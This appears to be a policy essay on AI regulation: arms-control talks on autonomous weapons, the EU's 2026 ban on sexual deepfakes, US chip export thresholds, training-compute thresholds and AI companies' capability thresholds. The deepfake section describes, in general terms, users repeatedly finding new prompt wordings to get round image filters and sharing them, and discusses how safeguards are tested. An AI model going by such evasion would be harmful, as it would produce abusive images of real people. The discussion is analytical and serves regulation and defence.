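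The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, a word that WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, highlights. A mandate to "negotiate" a protocol would have committed them to aim for a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that under the adopted mandate, the expert group writes the text and then recommends its legal status.

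A mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted one. But that committee knew it was writing a convention, while the weapons group knows only that it is writing an instrument, so each state can go on hoping for a different kind. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding treaty "is still open". Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the outcome "pushing the can down the road".

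The General Assembly offers another route because it decides by vote. In October, 163 states supported a resolution there calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to the ICRC's statement after the conference. A treaty written by a willing majority could include the rules the ICRC wants, but the United States and Russia could stay out of it, as they did with the landmine ban. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere because that could split the rules in two. India and Russia also want to keep the talks in the convention.

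### What would settle the dispute

Governments could settle much of the argument over the definition by working through cases. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, delegates discussed realistic scenarios in four workshops that UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held during the group's last session. If states published their answers, everyone could see whether they agree about the column on the river road, how many minutes the operators' decision stays valid, and whether a locked autonomous mode counts. Ireland's delegate doubted that anyone could write a watertight definition before negotiations begin. An agreed list of worked cases would not need to be watertight, and states could add to it as weapons change.

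Whether existing law is enough depends partly on how states apply it. The American proposal for voluntary exchanges might encourage states to share their legal reviews. If the reviews showed that states were rejecting unreliable weapons and limiting the time and area of attacks, the case for new rules would weaken. It would strengthen if armies were sending munitions to search for targets for hours over inhabited areas with their lawyers' approval. Until more states publish their reviews, both sides will base their arguments largely on what they expect states to do.

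The instrument's legal status depends on what the major military powers are willing to accept, so evidence cannot settle it. Türkiye's statement suggests a way to judge the text that the group produces by 2028. If Türkiye could sign it without changing how its army builds or uses these weapons, the text will have added little to the law of war beyond a common vocabulary.

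## When a general-purpose system can do the banned thing: the EU ban on sexual deepfakes

If a rule defines autonomous weapons by capability, any drone that could strike without its pilot counts as one. Image software has the same problem on a larger scale. A model that can change the colour of a woman's coat in a photograph can often remove her clothes too, so a ban on every system able to make fake nudes of real people could take many ordinary photo editors off the market. But a ban covering only apps sold for that purpose would miss tools that millions of people already use.

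### The Grok episode

In late December 2025 the social network X gave Grok, the chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, new picture-editing abilities. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how people used them to make sexual images of women and girls and shared the results directly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444. Tens of thousands involved minors, according to a Croatian report, Dalmacija Danas' *Europska unija raspravlja o zabrani AI pornografije*. X announced restrictions in January.

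Sexualised images include more than nudes. The images that caused the outrage included fakes of the Swedish deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which draws on Politico. The ban the EU later passed covers intimate parts and sexual acts, so most bikini pictures fall outside it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of the three million images the ban would have covered.

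European regulators almost immediately opened investigations into X under two existing laws, the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). By March 2026, British authorities were also examining X and xAI, according to The Insider's *В ЕС хотят запретить генерацию интимных изображений реальных людей*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report. The trade news site Biometric Update reports that 61 data protection authorities issued a joint statement on the dangers of image generators built into social networks.

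Seck and Maier point out that the Digital Services Act helps against a deepfake only when someone shares it on a platform. From 2027, a separate EU directive will require every member state to criminalise producing such images and then making them accessible to the public. Neither law bans the tools used to make them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the new ban, says in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he wanted to target the technology instead of reprimanding platforms.

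### What the ban covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices the Act forbids outright. One concerns intimate images of real people made without their consent, and the other child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

The ban, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, covers supplying or using an AI system that "generates or manipulates realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. It doesn't cover obvious cartoons, which aren't realistic, or invented faces, which don't belong to an identifiable person. Only the person has to look or sound real, so a lifelike nude of a politician walking on the moon would count.

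Negotiators argued over what "intimate parts" means. Dalmacija Danas reports that the European Commission proposed a list that included "fully exposed" buttocks and female nipples, and that politicians disagreed about adding breasts. They feared that a precise list would ban one harmful picture and allow another nearly as bad, while a loose phrase would leave too much to regulators and courts. Lawmakers put only the phrase "intimate parts" in the binding article and put the list, which now includes exposed breasts, in a recital. A court can use the list as a guide and still depart from it.

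Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the particular image. A woman who once posed nude has not consented to an AI-generated sex scene, and consent to one AI image does not cover the next. A company may still sell a tool for making sexual images of real people if it has a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. Doctors may use AI to depict the body of a patient who cannot consent, for example in an emergency.

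Some edits to existing intimate pictures are lawful without new consent. Someone may brighten a nude photograph or add a caption, but may not use AI to expose more of the body or change the sexual act.

The ban on child sexual abuse material is stricter. It has no consent rule and no allowance for minor edits, and it covers wholly synthetic material. Its one exception applies where national law recognises a right to handle the material, for instance when police generate it to investigate a crime.

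### When a provider breaks the ban

On their own, these provisions could cover any system that produces the images. A further paragraph narrows them for providers, the companies or people who put a system on the market or into service. A provider breaks the ban if making such images is the system's intended purpose. Since providers largely define that purpose, the provider of an undressing app could try to avoid the ban by calling the app a fashion editor.

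The drafters closed this gap with another route to liability, which applies whatever the stated purpose. A provider also breaks the ban if both of these things are true:

- Users can foreseeably and reproducibly get the images from the system without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the images and to correct misuse that the provider sees or hears about.

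According to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a general-purpose image, video or audio tool is not banned just because it can make sexual deepfakes, and in practice what matters is whether the provider can show that its safeguards are adequate. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority similarly said, "This is not a strict prohibition" (quoted in Soares, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, 2026). For general tools, the ban works more like a safety duty, but with the fines set by the Act for banned practices.

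### What counts as a safeguard

The recitals list measures a provider can take before and after the system generates an image. The provider can remove harmful pictures from the training data and train the model to refuse. The provider can also block prompts, scan images before the user sees them, detect abusive accounts and act on complaints. The recitals include usage restrictions too, but William Fry's lawyers think a provider would struggle to prove that contract terms alone were adequate.

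Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the images, but the article itself requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" them. A filter that cuts abusive images by 90 per cent might therefore satisfy the recitals but not the article. Lawmakers did not specify an acceptable failure rate.

The choice of measure matters because abusers can try again. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of getting past a filter. The chance that a user gets at least one image then depends on how many attempts the provider allows:

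| How often the filter fails | Chance of an image in 5 attempts | Chance of an image in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 41% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

A company whose filter fails once in 100 attempts, but which suspends accounts after five attempts, does better than a company with a filter ten times as good and no limit. Users learn from each refusal and can open new accounts, so their real chances of success are probably higher. The calculation still suggests that a regulator should test the whole service, including how it handles persistent users, and not just count the prompts the filter stops.

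### Four systems under the test

A dedicated undressing app is easy to judge. Its advertising shows its purpose, and it would be lawful only if it reliably collected consent from the people in the photographs, consent that few of its customers could supply. If the provider advertises it as a tool for trying on clothes, a regulator can upload a photograph and check the result. Real try-on apps fall outside the ban as long as they do not expose intimate parts.

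A large image model with working filters stays on the market, even if the same model could make fake nudes with the filters off. In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the ban but warned that it must not apply to legitimate uses. The recitals partly address that concern by stating that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images. A researcher who gets one fake nude out of the model after two weeks of trying has not shown that ordinary users can reproduce it, and the provider can fix the weakness she found.

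Now suppose that the filters on this model fail repeatedly. Every week, users find a new wording, share it on a forum and use it to get the images until the provider blocks it. The outcome is foreseeable and easy to reproduce, so whether the model is still lawful depends on its safeguards, even if the model itself has not changed. If rival services refuse the same requests, the provider has fallen behind the state of the art. If every service fails in the same way, the provider can argue that it acted reasonably, but a regulator can answer that nobody's safeguards "reliably prevent" the images.

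The ban did not yet apply during the Grok episode, but a similar episode today would probably fall under this part of the test. X's January restrictions would count in its favour as a correction. A regulator would still have to ask why the company released the feature without those restrictions, since misuse of a photo editor on a large social network is foreseeable.

The fourth case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run it. A user then fine-tunes it on pornography, or trains a small add-on file, so that it undresses people in images. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, published on a Swedish site that campaigns for internet freedom, Alexandersson (2026) concludes that someone who supplies a system altered for this purpose can fall under the ban. The AI Act's exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned practices.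 He thinks it is less clear whether the ban applies to someone who distributes only the weights.

The original developer's responsibility depends on whether the user's change was a "significant technical modification". Training an add-on takes some skill, but once somebody has posted it online, anyone can install it in minutes. The developer is probably not responsible if regulators judge the effort of training the add-on, but if they judge the effort of installing it, the developer may be responsible for add-ons it has never seen.

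Many open models may need no modification. The monitoring group AI Forensics tested leading image tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of nine would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3 per cent had any moderation. The providers of such tools cannot rely on the argument about modification.

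### The narrower test for users

A deployer, the Act's term for a person or organisation that uses a system, breaks the ban only by using the system "for the purpose of" making the forbidden material. The ban covers a user who tricks a well-protected model into producing a fake nude, but not an advertising agency that gets one by accident or makes ordinary pictures with a tool that has poor safeguards.

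Alexandersson's claim that the ban also applies to private individuals is doubtful, because the Act's general definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, and the 2026 amendments did not change that definition. A teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph may therefore not be a deployer. National criminal law may cover him, but the EU directive will require that only if he then makes the picture accessible to the public. The AI Act would still apply to the company whose tool he used.

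### Objections and replies

Providers object that they cannot know in advance what "reasonable" means. In Kaplow's terms, the ban on dedicated apps is close to a rule, while the safeguards test is a standard whose meaning regulators will settle later. To reduce the uncertainty, the Commission published draft guidelines on the day the bans took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies therefore have to comply before the guidelines are final.

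The duty is tied to the state of the art, so it becomes stricter as filters improve. A fixed list of required filters would be more predictable, but abusers would soon learn to get round it, and companies would have little reason to do more. Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that the ban should at least force large companies to think harder about protection.

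Developers of open models make the more specific complaint that they cannot recall published weights, whereas a company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter overnight. The recitals allow for this by requiring only corrections that are reasonable given how the provider released the system, with open-source releases as the example. But this also makes the ban weakest for the models that abusers can use most freely. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, calls for the EU to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly. A sensible compromise would ask more of developers before release, when they can still clean the training data and test the model, and less afterwards.

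Victims' advocates think the ban leaves too much out. Soares reports three of their concerns:

- A victim has to be identifiable, for instance by her face, name or online account. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's rights advocate, argues that this raises the threshold for protection.
- Ideas of intimacy differ. Some Muslim women may experience a fake picture of themselves without a hijab as a serious violation, although the ban does not cover it.
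- Silvia Semenzin, who studies digital violence, argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims do not have to prove its absence.

The new rules partly address Semenzin's concern, since a provider whose tool is meant for sexual images of real people must be able to show that those people consented. They are less helpful to a woman who finds a fake of herself online and does not know which tool made it. The hijab example is harder to address because, although lawmakers could protect whatever each person considers intimate, a filter cannot detect that from a photograph.

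Shultz and colleagues identify practical gaps in the ban. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, 46 of them women. Only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a politician's portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing tool. These sites may not generate images themselves, so it is unclear whether their owners supply an AI system. EU law also sets no fixed deadline for platforms to remove the images, while the United States and the United Kingdom now require removal within 48 hours.

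### The British offence

The United Kingdom chose a narrower target and a harsher penalty than the EU. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, criminalises making, possessing or distributing an AI tool made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison. A general image model with poor filters is not such a tool, so its developer would not commit this offence but could still fail the EU's safeguards test. The British offence also covers someone who has an add-on built to create such images but has not yet used it, whereas the EU bans cover supplying and using a system and do not mention possession.

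Making a child abuse image is a crime in Britain, so safety testers who checked whether an AI model would produce one risked committing that crime if it did. In November 2025 the government proposed a defence that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests.

This problem is worse in the EU, because a provider has to demonstrate that its safeguards work. The recitals count testing a system's compliance as a legitimate use, but the exception depends on a defence under national law. A company with staff in several countries may therefore need legal advice in each before it tests anything. A list of authorised testers, as in Britain, gives clearer protection but excludes independent researchers who are not on it. The EU's other ban does not raise this difficulty, because adults can consent to testers using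 their photographs.

### What the first decisions would show

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement, though many national authorities still lacked the legal powers in June. The Commission has authority over AI systems built into the largest online platforms, which would include Grok on X. On the first day, it also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services. This route is promising because the Commission can reach an app store more easily than an anonymous developer abroad.

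Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 undressing sites, which together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, according to 444. UA.News, citing Agora's findings, reports that nine of the ten most popular sites in the EU were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge the ban, but if the same sites are still open in mid-2027, it will have failed even in its clearest cases.

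Fines may do little against such sites. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the maximum for a large company is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. An undressing app with sales of €2 million a year could be fined at most €140,000, while a company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million for inadequate filters. Regulators will depend more on getting small operators' apps removed from the market.

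A decision against a dedicated app would mainly show whether European authorities can enforce the ban against companies outside the EU. A decision on a general image model would reveal far more about the safeguards test, especially if the regulator published how many attempts its testers made, how many succeeded and how quickly the provider responded to reports. If a regulator investigated a company, found its safeguards adequate and published the reasons, that would be just as useful, because other providers would learn what safeguards are enough. They cannot learn this from a fine against a company that had no filters.

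## Whether numerical thresholds mark the right place

The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes does not tell providers how often a filter may fail, which a numerical threshold would settle. Governments use numbers to limit exports of AI chips and to identify models that need extra scrutiny, and AI companies use stated levels of ability to decide when a model needs more protection. Each threshold stands in for a danger that is harder to measure. It works only while it closely tracks that danger, but companies design their products with the threshold in mind.

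### The American chip formula

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, began to require a licence for selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials would normally refuse it. BIS wanted to keep China from using the chips to train AI for weapons and surveillance. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these criteria:

- a processing score of at least 4,800
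- a link that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips

A chip's score is the trillions of operations it can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The speed of the link between chips mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, scored 4,992, and its link ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

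Because the rule covered only chips that met both criteria, Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. Within weeks the company offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800 followed in 2023 with the same link speed and a score of about 15,800, more than three times the cutoff.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the formula in October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) states that chips below the old limits were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications. The new formula dropped link speed and added "performance density", the chip's score divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* quotes the agency's explanation that a buyer could otherwise get the power of a restricted chip by "simply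 purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips".

The rewrite also put a middle band under the restricted chips. For chips made for data centres, the rules on sales to China became:

| Score | Density | What the seller must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Get a licence, which officials normally refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Get a licence, which officials normally refuse |
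| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days |
| Anything lower | Anything lower | Nothing under this formula |

During the 25 days, officials decide whether the sale needs a licence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls this band a "gray zone". It resembles the reporting duties that accompany the bans in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because a chip in the band can't be freely exported but isn't presumed to be forbidden.

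### One chip through the formula

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the rewrite. It can do 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 148 × 16, or 2,368. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the score is the same. The silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

The H20 falls outside the top tier because its score of 2,368 is far below 4,800 and, although that score is above 1,600, its density is well short of 5.92. It also misses both ways into the middle tier. Its score is 32 points below the 2,400 minimum for one, and its density is below the 3.2 minimum for the other, so a seller did not even have to notify BIS.

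The H20 was one of three chips that Nvidia designed for China at the time, and each of them fits under a different edge of the formula:

| Chip | Score | Density | The limit it just avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Score of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Score of 1,600 |

### Why products gather under a cutoff

Chinese customers wanted the most powerful chip they could lawfully buy, and Nvidia wanted to sell it to them. Raising a chip's score from 2,300 to 2,390 makes it slightly more attractive, but raising it another ten points adds a government review that could end the sale. Any maker in that position will design its chip to score just below the threshold.

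A cutoff can be in the right place even if many products fall just below it. Many drivers go 54 miles per hour where the limit is 55, which is what the limit is for. Clustering becomes a problem when the cutoff leaves out a factor that affects the danger, because designers can then reduce what it measures and keep the other dangerous features.

The chip formula leaves out memory, but a chip that is answering users' questions spends much of its time fetching parts of the model from memory. The H20's memory was faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's best chip when BIS rewrote the rule, so the H20 was good for running models even though it was weak for training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 because of the chip's memory and link speeds. The government allowed sales again that summer, and Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang,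 agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from AI chips sold in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

Buyers with enough money, electricity and time can also make up much of the difference in computing power by using more chips. About seven H20s have the same total score as one H100. A limit on each chip therefore makes large-scale training more expensive without preventing it.

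### What Chinese companies may buy in late 2026

In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips and began to judge applications case by case. The new policy covers chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. In 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to comply with the rule, but this time officials set the limits to fit the chips they meant to cover, including AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900.

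| Product or service | Position of Chinese companies in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20 | Vetted buyers, although the 2023 formula does not cover it |
| Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips | Case-by-case licences |
| Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips | Barred |
| Renting a large amount of computing power abroad | The data centre's supplier or operator needs a licence |

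Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for selling the H200 to China. Independent testers must check the chips in the United States, buyers must screen their own customers, and sales to China may not exceed half of what Nvidia ships to American customers. The sales cap addresses the danger most directly, because it limits the total computing power that reaches China, not just the power of each chip.

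Very few of these chips are reaching mainland China at present. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them to China, and did not explain why. China also restricts their import because it wants its companies to use domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

Whether the United States was right to move the cutoff depends on its aim. The H200 is roughly 18 months behind Nvidia's best products, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). If the aim is to keep American companies ahead, a fixed cutoff grows too strict as technology advances, and officials should raise it. But if the aim is to stop the Chinese military from training a particular kind of model, the cutoff should stay where it was, because a chip that could train such a model in 2022 still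 can. Democrats in Congress made the second kind of argument when they opposed the change, saying the chips would help China's military.

### Limits on goods and access from a distance

A Chinese company can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there on chips it does not own and download the result, without any chip crossing a border.

BIS addressed part of this problem in 2023 by requiring a licence to sell restricted chips to Chinese-owned data centres in third countries. But a locally owned data centre could still buy the chips and rent out time on them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the agency's earlier advice that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some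 of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

A new rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to supply or transfer restricted chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 points of processing score. That is about 750 H100s or H200s at full power, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit also applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

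The threshold counts total computing power, so a customer gains nothing by renting many weak chips instead of a few strong ones. BIS also adds together data centres that are networked to work as one. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips could not exchange results fast enough, but it could run copies of a finished model at each site. The threshold is therefore probably better suited to limiting training than everyday use. The rule has already had some effect, since the president of the Chinese company Tencent said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

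The agency also claims that the 2023 rule had forbidden such rentals all along. Companies that relied on its earlier advice may now face accusations over contracts they thought were lawful. A precise number is supposed to spare companies this surprise, but the dispute is over whether a chip in Malaysia that does a Chinese company's computing was exported "for" that company.

Limits also have to be enforced. The Indian Express reports on a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips, which nobody may sell to China. The patterns aren't enough to tell whether the chips were smuggled into China or rented abroad.

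### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would restrict exports of a model's core technology if the model was trained on "important data" and either has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). "Important data" means data that could endanger national security or public safety if it leaked.

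The draft and the American rule treat remote access in opposite ways. Under the draft, running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface would not, according to RTTNews' *China Proposes Export Controls On 23 AI Technologies Amid U.S. Tech Rivalry* (2026).

The two governments are protecting different things. A company that rents American chips gets nearly all their benefit without possessing them. A foreigner who asks a Chinese model questions gets answers, but the model stays on the provider's servers, and the provider can cut off access. The distinction is less clear than the draft implies, because a customer can collect millions of answers and use them to train a rival model that copies some of the original's abilities.

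The limit of 2 trillion parameters will soon cover many ordinary products, since Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. The top-ten test adjusts itself, but a developer cannot know in advance whether the test will cover it, because its rank depends on what competitors release. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that exporters must register transfers of all the listed technologies until the list is final, and suggests that the government is collecting data to decide what to license. A threshold set after a year of registrations will probably work better than a guess.

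### Counting the operations in training

Rules on AI models often base their thresholds on the number of operations used in training. A developer can estimate this figure before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run, and a regulator can check it against chip purchases and electricity bills. Tests of a model's abilities can't be run until the model exists.

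The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines who has the burden of proof, but the final classification depends on evidence about the model.

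California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes later fine-tuning, and developers can't rebut the classification as they can in Europe. Developers of models above the threshold must publish safety information, and the largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls outside the Californian law, but its developer has duties in Europe because the model is treated as a potential systemic risk.

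The American limit on rented chips, a total score of 12,000,000, amounts to 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips reach 40 per cent of their top speed, as is plausible in a large training run, they do about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a year. A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit could train a model near the European threshold every year without anyone needing a licence, but would need a decade to reach the Californian one.

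Better methods weaken all such thresholds. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At the central rate, these are the operations needed to match a model that originally took 10<sup>26</sup>:

| Time since the original model | Operations needed |
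|---|---|
| At the start | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

A little over two years after a model crosses California's threshold, someone could train an equally capable model below the European threshold. The range is from about 17 months to nearly four years.

DeepSeek-V3 shows that a model trained with much less computation than the European threshold can match one trained above it. Meta reported that its Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 five months later, and it did as well or better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. Outside estimates put its training compute at roughly a tenth of Llama's, well under the threshold. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to fall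 outside the 2022 export rule.

As chips become cheaper, more companies train unremarkable models that exceed a fixed computing threshold. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations by June 2025. The threshold therefore covers more harmless models and also misses more dangerous ones. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation, but raising it would exempt some dangerous models and lowering it would cover more harmless ones.

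The number of training operations is also a poor guide to how a developer uses the finished model. A company can get better results without more training by letting the same model reason for hours or by running thousands of copies together.

The number can still be useful as a first filter. A regulator with a small staff cannot test every model, and the most capable models at any given time have usually taken the most computing power to train. The mistakes matter more if regulators use the number alone to decide what is forbidden.

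### A ban with a monitored band beneath it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, published a draft treaty in November 2025 in which the number does decide. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training worldwide:

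| Operations in training | Treatment |
|---|---|
| More than 10<sup>24</sup>, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> in further training of an existing model | Banned |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Allowed if inspectors can monitor it |
| Less than 10<sup>22</sup> | Allowed |

The draft's ban on training starts at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU only asks questions. Every leading model of 2025 was above that limit, though people could keep using existing models. The drafters set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need. This gives the draft the wide safety margin that campaigners for red lines defend, but also the same drawback of forbidding many training runs that would do no harm.

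The monitored band lets inspectors see which developers are approaching the ban. The treaty would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in registered facilities. At 40 per cent of top speed, 16 H100s could do 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about 18 days, but would need five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Someone with an unregistered set of that size could secretly train a model in the monitored band, but could not realistically train a banned one with today's methods.

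Those methods would improve. If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, then after three years a lawful run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would match one that now takes about 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The drafters respond by banning research that brings superintelligence closer, including work on more efficient training. This answers the objection, but it turns a rule about data centres into a rule about what scientists may study and publish. Inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use, but they may struggle to detect a better algorithm that exists only in a few people's notebooks. Scher and his colleagues accept that advances in AI could make their agreement less effective, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

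### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

AI companies usually define their own thresholds by what a model can do. In the policy Anthropic applied in 2025, one threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use weapons such as biological ones. A model that reached it needed stronger safeguards, including filters that block dangerous conversations and better protection against theft.

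In May 2025 Anthropic applied these safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, without deciding whether the model had reached the threshold. It said it could clearly rule this out for earlier models but not for Opus 4.

In one Anthropic test, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and others with Claude Opus 4 as well. Graders gave the first group an average of 25 per cent and the second 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had judged in advance that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, so the model was slightly under that limit. But the trial was small, and both averages had a margin of 13 points either way. Taken at face value, those margins allow for anything from a 1.3-fold improvement (50 against 38 per cent) to a 6.3-fold one (76 against 12), so the true improvement could be above or below the limit.

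A company that waited for proof of danger would have released the model with its ordinary safeguards. Anthropic's approach instead requires evidence that the model is safe, which creates a safety margin whose width depends on the quality of the tests. A larger trial would narrow the margin and might have cleared the model, so the company has a good reason to test more carefully. But if models become so capable that no affordable test can clear them, the standard will treat every new model alike and won't show which are most dangerous.

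The harm a mistake would do also affects whether the standard is reasonable. Anthropic kept selling Claude Opus 4, and an unnecessary filter mostly inconveniences a few biologists. If "cannot be ruled out" had triggered a ban on release, a small, noisy trial would have kept a useful product from everyone.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The acceleration it had observed from its current models was not enough on its own to support the announcement.

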